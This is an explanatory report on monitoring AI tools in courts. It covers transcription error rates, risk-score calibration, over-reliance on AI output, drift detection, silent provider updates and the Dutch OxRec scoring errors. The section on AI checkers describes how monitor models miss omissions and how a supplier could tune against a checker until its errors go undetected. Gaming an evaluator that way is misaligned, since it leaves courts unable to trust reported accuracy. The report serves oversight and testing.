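The standard measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which compares the tool's text with a correct transcript made by a person:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the tool replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a witness says "I did not see him" and the tool writes "I did see him", the error rate for that sentence is one in five. Over a sitting of 45,000 words, dropping that "not" adds about 0.002 percentage points to the error rate, the same as dropping an "um".

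Pronouns, like negatives, are words to watch. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that about 10% of the transcript content was wrong in the recordings it examined. About 60% of the errors were substitutions, most often of pronouns, which people tend to pronounce indistinctly in ordinary speech. Replacing "I" with "he" is a serious error in evidence about who hit whom.

The remedy is to count critical words separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) applies the word error formula to sums of money alone, because those are the words that cost money in a negotiation. For medical conversations, *Beyond WER* (2026) reports the share of conversations with at least one clinically relevant negation error, such as "fever" for "no fever". A court can do the same with its list of serious errors:

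critical error rate = errors on critical words / critical words in the correct transcript

The court can also report the share of hearings with at least one such error, which is easier for a judge to use. Neither figure includes correct sentences attributed to the wrong speaker, so reviewers have to count those separately. The court should also set its rules for punctuation, hesitations and numbers in advance, because treating "18,000" and "eighteen thousand" as different would raise the error rate without any change in the tool.

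### Summaries, translations and research answers

A summary has no single correct wording, so the reviewer counts facts. Before opening the summary, the reviewer lists the material facts and arguments in the file. The court can then calculate two rates:

unsupported rate = statements in the summary that the file does not support / all statements in the summary

omission rate = material facts missing from the summary / all material facts on the reviewer's list

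If a summary makes 20 statements, one of them unsupported, and leaves out three of the 12 facts on the list, its unsupported rate is 5% and its omission rate is 25%. The court needs both figures because a supplier could improve the first by making summaries shorter, which would probably worsen the second. Citations help a reader check the statements in a summary but don't help them find omissions.

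Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a fact is material. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest separating questions with one right answer from those on which experts can reasonably differ. If reviewers disagree about whether a summary mentions the limitation defence, for example, someone has made a mistake. Whether the summary gives the defence enough space is a matter of judgment, so the court should record the spread of opinion.

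A bilingual reviewer can use the same two rates for a translation, and should record any reversal of meaning separately. For a research tool, a reviewer looks up every citation and counts those that don't exist, don't support the point or are no longer good law. The reviewer also counts the leading authorities that the answer omits.

### Risk scores

Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is misleading for risk scores. If 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will is 95% accurate but fails to identify anyone who does. Evaluators need three other measures.

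The first concerns ranking. Take every possible pair made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of pairs in which the person who reoffended had the higher score:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored from 0.64 to 0.73, so those tools put roughly three in ten pairs in the wrong order. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found scores from 0.57 to 0.75.

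AUC does not show whether the percentages are right. If a programming error halved every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. Calibration does reveal such an error, because it compares predicted with actual rates. The court groups people by predicted risk and calculates:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of people in the group × gap between predicted and actual rate)

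Suppose 400 people have a predicted risk of 10% and 52 of them (13%) reoffend, while 100 have a predicted risk of 40% and 30 of them (30%) reoffend. The tool understated the risk of the larger group by three points and overstated the risk of the smaller group, the people most likely to be locked up, by ten. Weighted by group size, the calibration error is 4.4 points, even though the predicted total of 80 reoffenders is close to the actual 82. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies report calibration. If a tool gives only risk categories, the court needs the supplier's expected reoffending rate for each category to make this comparison.

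Error rates by group show who bears the mistakes once a court treats scores above some cut-off as high risk:

false positive rate = people scored high risk who did not reoffend / all who did not reoffend

false negative rate = people scored low risk who did reoffend / all who reoffended

These rates can differ between groups even when a high score means the same thing in each. For example, a tool might score two groups of 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who reoffend as high risk, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 27%. In the second, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 80 of 800, or 10%. No adjustment to an imperfect tool can make all these rates equal while the groups reoffend at different rates.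 Choosing which inequality to tolerate is a policy decision, so a court should publish the rates rather than a single verdict that the tool is "fair".

### Outcomes that come late or never

A court can check a transcript the same afternoon, but it has to wait two years to check a score that predicts reoffending within two years. By then, the tool and the people it scores may both have changed. If a person is kept in custody, the court can't find out whether they would have reoffended if released.

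The score also affects the outcome it predicts. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If a high score leads to close supervision that works, the person does not reoffend and the score looks like a false alarm. Detention can also cause someone to lose a job and make later offending more likely, in which case the score looks more accurate than it was.

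Staff can do part of the check without outcome data, by recalculating a random sample of scores by hand from the original records and the published formula. This would reveal installation faults like those that affected OxRec, but not flaws in the formula itself. Courts can also use earlier outcomes, such as missed hearings or breaches within six months, on the assumption that a tool that predicts these badly will also predict later offending badly. Missed hearings have the advantage that the court records them itself, whereas rearrests depend partly on where the police patrol, and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

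The simplest way to estimate reoffending for people in custody is to assume that, if released, they would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Suppose 100 people have a score of 30%, judges release 60, and 15 of those (25%) reoffend. On this assumption, the true rate for all 100 is 25%, and the score is too high. But judges may have detained the other 40 for good reasons that the score leaves out. If 15 of them would have reoffended, the score was exactly right. Without any assumption, the true rate could be anything from 15%, if none of the 40 would have reoffended, to 55%, if all of them would have.

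Researchers have two ways to narrow that range. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can use what happened to people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to similar people whom strict judges detained. This works only if assignment really is random, and it gives no estimate for people whom even the most lenient judge would detain. Researchers can also adjust for everything the judge knew. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, could plausibly attempt this in Utah because judges there made the first bail decision from documents, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same documents. In an ordinary hearing, a judge also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, so the assumption that researchers have adjusted for everything the judge knew would be much harder to defend.

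A court can also show the score to judges in a random half of cases. This measures the score's overall effect on decisions and later offending, though it still does not reveal what a particular detained person would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses one such trial and finds that a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate.

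### Is review by judges enough?

Arizona's code of judicial administration requires human review of all AI-generated material, according to NCSC, so like California's rule, it relies on people to catch errors. If reviewers catch nearly every error, a separate monitoring programme might seem a waste of scarce staff.

The share of AI errors that people catch can be measured. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, and its rate is the number of wrong outputs people accept divided by the number they see. In the tutoring tasks that *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes, tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, and laypeople did so 75.5% of the time. Both groups did worse than people who had no AI suggestion. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark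 and said that it came from either a person or an AI. The experts were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark if they believed it came from an AI (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

The evidence from courts is more reassuring than the evidence from tutors and teachers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of a tool's recommendations fell over time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Over-reliance was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The law students in Los Angeles also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some on points that unaided students got right.

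But most of the court research concerns risk scores, which judges have their own views about and can easily ignore. A fluent summary is harder to disregard when the judge has not read the file. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings with invented quotations and misstated case outcomes after litigants pointed out the errors, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. Lack of time can also lead courts to miss errors, even without AI. In a random sample of 92 default judgment requests in Los Angeles, six had a defect that ruled out judgment, but the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers studied. No AI was involved, and the court had only about four minutes per case.

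Review by judges is a useful safeguard but a poor monitoring system. If a tool makes serious errors in 4% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of them, 1.6% of cases still go out with an error. A court that relies on review alone doesn't know how often the tool makes serious errors or what share of them reviewers catch. It can estimate the share caught by planting known errors in the tool's output for closed cases, giving the files to staff as an exercise, and counting how many errors they find. It should never do this with a live case.

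### Why override rates are ambiguous

A log of overrides, such as Takshashila proposes, can mislead in either direction. In Catalonia, officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Officials disagreeing so rarely looks like too much deference, although some of those prisoners may not have reoffended because officials acted on the score.

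A high override rate is no easier to interpret, because it does not necessarily mean that judges studied the recommendation and disagreed with it. In Utah, judges who saw the risk tool's recommendation departed from it in 51.7% of cases. Imai and colleagues found that the decisions of judges who had not seen it differed from it in 57.7% of cases, so most of the apparent overrides would have happened anyway.

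Overrides do not necessarily correct errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, so the override rate changed although the tool had not. Misconduct by defendants changed little. Research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An override log is most useful for choosing which cases to check, and the court should break it down by group.

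### AI models as checkers

Reading 300 files takes weeks, so courts and suppliers will want a second AI model to check the first. The checker can read every output and may well be good at spotting claims that the file does not support, but omissions are a known weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight checker designs on medical notes, in which the checkers did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Results improved somewhat when the checker compared each fact in the conversation with the note, one at a time. A court could ask for each argument in the parties' papers to be checked against the output in the same way.

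To check the checker, people first review a set of outputs without seeing its verdicts. The court then calculates two rates:

detection rate = bad outputs the checker flags / all outputs people judged bad

clearance rate = good outputs the checker passes / all outputs people judged good

Overall agreement with human reviewers is not enough, because it does not show what share of the unsafe cases a tool catches. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a checker disagrees with doctors on ten of 100 notes, missing five unsafe ones and raising five false alarms. Agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe or only five, but the checker catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the first case and none in the second.

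In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe how Netflix runs checkers on short texts that explain why it recommends a programme. Their test set began with about 900 texts, 54% of them bad, because a random sample would have contained too few bad texts to measure how often the checkers caught them. They stress that the set therefore does not show how often live texts fail. During live tests, people rated about 300 new texts every week to see whether the checkers still agreed with human ratings.

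Courts also need fresh human checks, especially of the output that the checker passes. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 summaries, 400 of them with a serious error, and the checker has a detection rate of 90% and a clearance rate of 95%. It flags 360 bad summaries and 480 good ones, so staff have 840 to read, and more than half are false alarms. The other 40 bad summaries are among the 9,160 it passes. A random sample of 300 of those would contain one or two bad summaries on average, and quite possibly none. Even if staff found no errors in the sample, the checker could still have missed about 90 bad summaries, which would make its detection rate only 80%. The court has to keep adding to this sample for months before it can rely on the checker.

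Small changes to a checker can have large effects. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial tools for writing medical notes, in which changing only the checker's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A court should therefore record the checker's model version and exact instructions, and test it again whenever either changes. Adding more checkers helps less than expected, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

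The checker's scores also become less trustworthy once a supplier uses them to improve the tool. A supplier that tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest score may have found the one whose errors the checker misses. Before the court accepts the new version, people who have not seen the checker's scores should compare it with the old version on cases the supplier has never had access to.

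## Detecting drift and unannounced changes to a tool

A sample of checked cases shows how often a tool was wrong in one period. To learn whether the tool is getting worse, a court has to compare periods, and the comparison it needs depends on whether the cases, the right answers or the tool itself has changed. The court can detect some of these changes from figures it already has, but it can detect others only if somebody works out the right answers again.

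### What a court can see without the right answers

Dolin and colleagues use the term *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to any given input the same. Suppose a court moves many hearings online, and the share of recordings made over an internet connection rises from 10% to 40%. A correct transcript still contains what the witness said, but the tool now receives more of the sound that it handles badly. The court can detect this change by counting its online hearings, without checking a single transcript, but it can't tell from the count whether accuracy has fallen.

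The proportion of cases with each correct answer can also change, which statisticians call *label shift*. If a debt buyer starts filing carelessly, more requests for default judgment will have defects, though the defective requests will look much like earlier ones. The court may notice that its tool flags more requests, but someone has to read some of them to know whether the flags are right.

*Concept drift* is a change in the link between the facts and the correct answer. If parliament extends the time limit for a claim from three years to four, a claim filed after three and a half years is no longer late. But the filings look the same as before, and a tool that applies the old limit gives the same outputs, so comparing either with last month's won't reveal the error. To find it, the court has to compare the tool's outputs with answers newly worked out under the current law. Courts know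 when a statute takes effect and can schedule a check for that week, but a gradual change in how people behave after release has no such date.

A change in the tool is easier to detect. If a provider replaces the model behind a translation tool, the court can run the same documents through the tool again and compare the two sets of translations. The court needs correct translations to check against only if it wants to judge which set is better.

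In practice the changes overlap, since a new statute brings new kinds of claim as well as new answers. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing first whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. Counting inputs takes little work and gives early warning, but only the second test shows harm, and it requires answers that have been checked.

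### The population stability index

Banks have the same problem as courts that use risk scores. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to find out whether it was right. In the meantime it can check whether its current customers resemble the ones it built the model on. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index as the most widely used measure for this:

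population stability index = sum over all categories of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

q is a category's share of people in the baseline period, P is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the shares have not changed, the index is zero.

Suppose a risk tool used to put 50% of people in the low category, 30% in the medium and 20% in the high, and now puts 40%, 30% and 30% there:

- low: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022
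- medium: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- high: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041

The total is about 0.06. By convention, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. A court following this convention would do nothing, even though 300 of every 1,000 people scored are now labelled "high risk", up from 200.

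The customary thresholds are only conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. Du Pisanie and colleagues' review includes a second measure, which averages the size of the change in each category. For the same figures it gives 0.15, above the 0.1 that they treat as practically significant, so the data pass the first test but fail this one.

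The lines are also the same however many people the court has scored. With three categories and a baseline that the court treats as exact, chance alone pushes the index above roughly 6 divided by the number of people about 5% of the time. For 1,000 people that limit is 0.006, so an index of 0.06 is ten times the limit and too large to dismiss as chance. For 100 people the limit is 0.06. A court that scores 50 people a month would cross the 0.1 line in about one month in 12 even if nothing had changed. More categories raise the limit. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the index a standard error, so a court can use a statistical test for drift instead of a rule of thumb. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simpler method, which is to simulate many random samples from the baseline shares and see how high the index goes by chance.

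Statistical significance doesn't settle whether a change matters, however. With 100,000 people, a move from 50% men to 50.5% is highly significant and of no practical interest. A court should start from the consequences and decide how many more people could receive a "high risk" label before someone has to look into it. A third measure in the review fits that approach, because it takes the largest relative change in any category:

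largest relative change = the highest value of |P − q| / q

In the example, the change is 50%. If the court had decided to investigate any change above 20%, it would have investigated this one. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a lower limit where more is at stake, and a label that can keep someone in custody would justify a low one. The weakness of this measure is that a few extra people can push a small category over the limit. A category that grows from four people in 400 to six has also grown by 50%.

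None of these measures explains a change. The review gives the example of a new lender that makes credit enquiries about everybody, which makes every customer look riskier although nobody is. The equivalent in a court would be a police force that starts recording warnings it used to give informally, which lengthens defendants' records without any change in their conduct. Two changes can also cancel out, for instance if defendants get younger but have fewer convictions. The court should therefore track the main inputs separately as well as the final score.

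### The cumulative sum chart

Once a court has checked answers, it can chart the error rate itself. Suppose it checks 200 cases a month, the tool's baseline error rate is 4%, and the next four months show 4%, 6%, 7% and 7%. A common alarm limit for a single month is three standard errors above the baseline:

0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 8.2%

The error rate stays below that limit in all four months, so a court that judged each month alone would never raise an alarm, even though the rate has nearly doubled.

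A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead. The court chooses an allowance, which is a rate it will tolerate, and an alarm line. Each month it calculates:

new total = previous total + error rate − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

With an allowance of 5% and an alarm line of 4 percentage points, the chart raises an alarm in month four:

| Month | Error rate | Difference from allowance | Running total |
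|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7% | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7% | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

The total never drops below zero, so good months cannot offset later bad ones. If the number of checks varies from month to month, it is easier to count errors than points. The court then adds up the errors above 5% of the cases checked. With 200 checks a month, the alarm line of 4 points equals eight excess errors.

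A sensible allowance is about halfway between the baseline (here 4%) and the rate the court wants to catch (6%). If the true rate stayed at 4%, random variation would cause a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. If it rose to 6%, the chart would raise an alarm after about five months on average, compared with about ten for the single-month limit. Raising the alarm line reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

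These figures depend on knowing the baseline. A court that measured 4% from 300 cases may have had a true rate of 5.5% from the start, and the chart would then eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had got worse. The alarm would still be useful, but it would be caused by a baseline that was measured too low rather than by drift.

The monthly samples also have to be comparable. Abou Mrad and colleagues point to risk-adjusted charts, which track surgical results against those expected for each patient. For transcripts, a court might expect serious errors in 2% of clear recordings and 6% of poor ones. It would then expect about eight errors in a sample with 100 of each, and about ten in a sample with 50 clear and 150 poor recordings. Comparing the actual count with the expected one helps the court tell whether errors rose because the recordings were harder to transcribe or because the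 tool got worse. The court should still report the unadjusted rate, because errors affect the people in the poor recordings whatever the cause.

The same arithmetic works for gaps between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tracks the difference between groups in how often a model gives them a particular prediction. It adds up each period's excess over an allowance of 11 percentage points and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 13 points adds two points each period and sets off the alarm in the sixth. Narla's data include COMPAS scores, but the drift was simulated, so the work demonstrates the method without measuring how often such gaps widen in real use.

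### False alarms from many tests

A court that tracks several kinds of error, each broken down by language, courthouse and type of case, could easily end up with 20 charts. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the court tests 20 independent measures every week, it should expect about one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. The chance of at least one in any given week is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. After a few months of false alarms, staff may well ignore a real one.

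Dividing the 5% among the 20 measures, so that each is tested at the 0.25% level, reduces false alarms to two or three a year, but the court then misses more real changes. With 200 checks and a 4% baseline, the limit for one measure rises from 6.3% to 7.9%. If the true error rate rose to 7%, the chance of detecting the change in a single round of checks would drop from about two in three to one in three.

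Another option is to keep the 5% level but draw a second sample after each alarm and act only if that sample also fails. This produces the same two or three false alarms a year and detects slightly more real changes, but it requires about one extra sample a week. The second sample must consist of new cases, because rechecking the same ones would only repeat a chance result. Other methods limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of these that remain valid when people look at the results repeatedly. They suit a national body that watches hundreds of charts, but a single court would probably need a statistician to run them.

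The simplest remedy is to have fewer alarms. A court can choose four or five measures that will trigger action, such as the serious error rate in high-stakes cases and the rate for each main language, and use the rest to work out what went wrong. It should choose them before seeing any results, because otherwise somebody will be tempted to promote whichever measure looks reassuring.

### Version records and fixed versions

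Charts show a change only after errors have accumulated. A court that uses a hosted language model (one that runs on a provider's servers and is reached over the internet) can often learn of a change sooner by tracking the model's versions.

Providers do not make changes to their models easy to detect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only five documented names that always refer to one fixed version. Other names refer to whichever version is the latest, and only two companies published a list showing which version that currently was. One name used by the Chinese company DeepSeek covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the companies that also ran a chatbot disclosed exactly which version was answering, so a court whose staff use these chatbots cannot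 record the version.

Hosted models do sometimes change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, of the probabilities that 189 hosted models gave to their next word. The checks found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 models. Two companies, when asked about some of these, said they could not share details. Nearly all the suspected changes affected models with published weights. A company that hosts such a model can still alter how it runs, even though a buyer might expect these models to be the most stable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheap method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model will shift that balance. A court's technical staff could run such a check every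 hour, but it shows only that something has changed, and the change may be harmless or even an improvement.

A useful version record covers more than the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a company can alter a product's standing instructions, safety filters, search sources or the rules for routing questions between models, all under an unchanged name. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. That could matter in a criminal court, whose files describe violence and abuse in detail. For each output, the court should therefore be able to look up:

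- the date and time
- the court product's version and the exact name of the model behind it
- the company that hosts the model
- the standing instructions, settings and filters
- the version of any glossary or legal database that the tool consulted

Where the provider offers a fixed version, the court should normally use it. This prevents most unexpected changes, but the filters around a fixed model can still change, and no provider in Abraham and Bucknall's sample gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering was the one in its published safety tests. Fixed versions also expire, and a tool that never changes will fall behind the law and the cases, so the court eventually has to move to a new version and needs a way to judge it.

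### Rerunning a reference set

A *reference set* is a fixed collection of cases with checked answers that the court runs through the tool repeatedly. It should include each language and type of case, the high-stakes cases, and any case the tool once got wrong. The court keeps the tool's earlier outputs along with the right answers. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the court should first run the set several times to measure how much the results vary without an update. It then reruns the set after every announced update, and on a regular schedule to catch unannounced ones.

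Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the old version got 12 of 300 cases wrong and the new one gets 21 wrong. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 300, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With the same cases, the court can look only at those whose results changed, say 12 that went from right to wrong and three that went from wrong to right. If the update had made no overall difference, the 15 changes would split at least that unevenly only about 3.5% of the time. Someone should also read the 12 new errors, because a single error that reverses the meaning of a statement in a custody case may be reason enough to refuse the update.

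The court also needs to update its reference answers when a statute changes, or it will mark a tool's correct new answer as wrong. It should keep most of the set secret, because suppliers will tune their products to any test they can see. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes national test sets for Indian law, in several languages, with minimum scores for approval. This is a good idea because small courts could never build these alone, but each court would still need some cases of its own that suppliers can't see.

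Even a well-kept reference set has a blind spot, which Abou Mrad and colleagues describe in connection with AI checkers: fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on the cases now coming in. A set built from 2025 courtroom recordings will produce the same results in 2027 even if most hearings have moved online and the transcripts have become much worse. So the court has to pair it with the random samples of fresh cases that it already draws to measure accuracy. Together they help to locate the cause:

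| Outputs on the reference set | Error rate on fresh cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Steady | No change large enough to detect |
| Same as before | Higher | The cases or the law have changed, or reviewers have become stricter |
| Different | Higher | The tool has changed, probably for the worse |
| Different | Steady | The tool has changed without visible harm so far |

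### Does an update need fresh approval?

In July 2026, National Law University, Jodhpur argued that the yearly audit in India's draft regulations is meaningless for cloud-hosted models that providers update weekly, because the system's behaviour will change after the court approves it. Such a model could be updated 52 times between audits.

This criticism is right about the audit but less fair to the scheme as a whole, since the Supreme Court of India's draft also requires continuous monitoring and lets the authorities order audits more often. However, the draft does not tie the monitoring or the extra audits to updates, so a court could comply fully and still run a new model for months before anyone tested it.

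The university proposes that any material update, retraining or modification by the provider should void the existing approval. Suppliers would have to give advance notice, and the tool would go through a fast-track reassessment under regulation 34(4). This would rightly prevent anyone from using a changed tool merely because the earlier version had passed.

However, this would be a very heavy burden on courts. The fast track covers only administrative tools that involve no personal data of the parties, do not affect adjudication and closely resemble an approved tool. A research assistant for judges or a program that summarises case files would not qualify, and would presumably need a full impact assessment after each update. Elsewhere, the university proposes limiting the fast track further, to tools that a preliminary assessment has classed as low-risk, which would exclude the tools whose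 updates matter most. Even on the fast track, the draft allows 30 days for a decision. A tool with weekly updates would lose its approval again before the court had finished reviewing the previous version, and one with quarterly updates could be out of use for up to 120 days a year. Courts would also have a reason to call updates immaterial, a term the proposal doesn't define.

The university also proposes that a national body approve the underlying models and local committees approve each use. This would reduce the amount of testing because one examination of a new model could serve a dozen court tools, although each court would still have to test the model on its own task.

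Other fields have tried to define which changes are significant. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies go through a new procedure when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. That works well for a filing checker. If the new version rejects documents that the old one accepted, the court has in effect changed its filing rules, and someone with authority to change them should decide. It works less well for transcription, where an update can do serious harm without changing any rule. Abraham and Bucknall suggest matching the response to the change: a full re-evaluation if the system's abilities or refusals shift markedly, updated documentation if its behaviour drifts past a threshold, and a logged notice if the company changes a component such as a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, so a court would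 have to set its own.

A more practical model is to approve changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that, under the EU's AI Act, retraining a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification only if the original assessment did not foresee it. When the FDA, the American medical regulator, authorises a device, it can also authorise a plan for future changes. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application if each follows the agreed procedure and meets preset acceptance criteria. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers record a change that fails and not implement it.

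A court could adopt the same arrangement when it first approves a tool. The plan would list the kinds of update it covers, the reference set and the pass marks, such as no new serious errors in custody cases and no significant rise elsewhere. Updates that pass would go live the same week, and those that fail would not be installed. Anything outside the plan, such as a new type of case, would need a full assessment. The supplier would have to keep the old version running during each test, and the reviews would take staff time. The Los Angeles researchers needed 14 minutes per review. At that rate, reading 100 summaries takes about 23 hours, so weekly updates would occupy one person for more than half of each week. A court that cannot spare that time should take updates less often, perhaps quarterly, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

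Judges and clerks also need to hear about some updates. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, observe that people learn over time when to trust a system, and that an update can make what they learned wrong without their noticing. Announcing every change would swamp users, so *Update Opacity* proposes telling them about changes that cross a threshold of relevance to their work. A judge doesn't need a model's version number, but one who has been checking for limitation defences because the summariser used to miss them needs to know if the new version catches those and misses counterclaims instead.

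## The Dutch probation algorithm that ran with errors for years

OxRec, the risk score that the Dutch probation service adopted in 2018, had errors from the first day, so drift monitoring would not have found them. Government inspectors discovered the errors only in 2025, when they compared the program code with the published formula. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid published the inspectors' report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), on 12 February 2026.

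### What OxRec predicts

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates how likely a person is to reoffend within one year and within two years. It gives separate figures for any offence ("general" reoffending) and for violent offences. A probation officer enters 13 facts, including the person's age, sex, length of detention, violent convictions, work, income, neighbourhood and drug use. Each fact raises or lowers a total, and a formula turns the total into a percentage and a category. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

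Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands. Their officers advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service, for example on whether treatment or a ban from certain places would reduce the risk of reoffending. They must fill in OxRec for everyone they advise on, and the software copies the result into the report that goes to court. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, though Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments.

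In 2023 and 2024, officers used the tool about 43,500 times a year. The number of people scored is probably lower, because officers also used OxRec during supervision and may have scored the same person more than once. The Dutch government Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* lists April 2018 as the start date. If other years were similar, officers used the tool roughly 340,000 times before the probation service stopped using it in February 2026.

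### The installation errors

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not. The probation service's software swapped them. It also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. For that group, the second error cancelled out the first:

| Person | Correct formula | Formula the software used | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
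| Detained for six months or more | Detained | Not detained | Too low |
| Detained for less than six months | Detained | Detained | None |
| Not detained | Not detained | Detained | Too high |

Correcting only the swap would therefore have given people with short detentions the wrong formula for the first time. The service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The letter mentions other changes, but not whether the service also changed the six-month rule.

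The third error was a wrong number in the software's formula for general reoffending. The published formula adds 0.571 to the total of a person who misuses drugs, but the software added 0.512. In a standard model of this type, that lowers a 40% risk to about 38%.

The service had also left out two facts that the original formula uses. It dropped migration background because scoring people on their ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch data for testing the formula did not cover it. Removing a fact properly means recalculating the weights of the others, which nobody did. Instead, the software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners whose data was used to build the formula had one. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. Officers could record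 mental health problems in general, but they had no way to enter psychosis even when they knew a suspect had it, so that suspect's score was lower than it should have been.

### What the 21% means

To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. It scored each one twice, once with the developers' formula and once the way the probation service's software did.

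| Result | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Category correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The algorithm put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong risk category for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. In both cases, categories that were too low were more than twice as common as categories that were too high. The risk percentages were never exactly right, but many errors did not change the category. For example, a person who scored 35% instead of 37% was still a medium risk.

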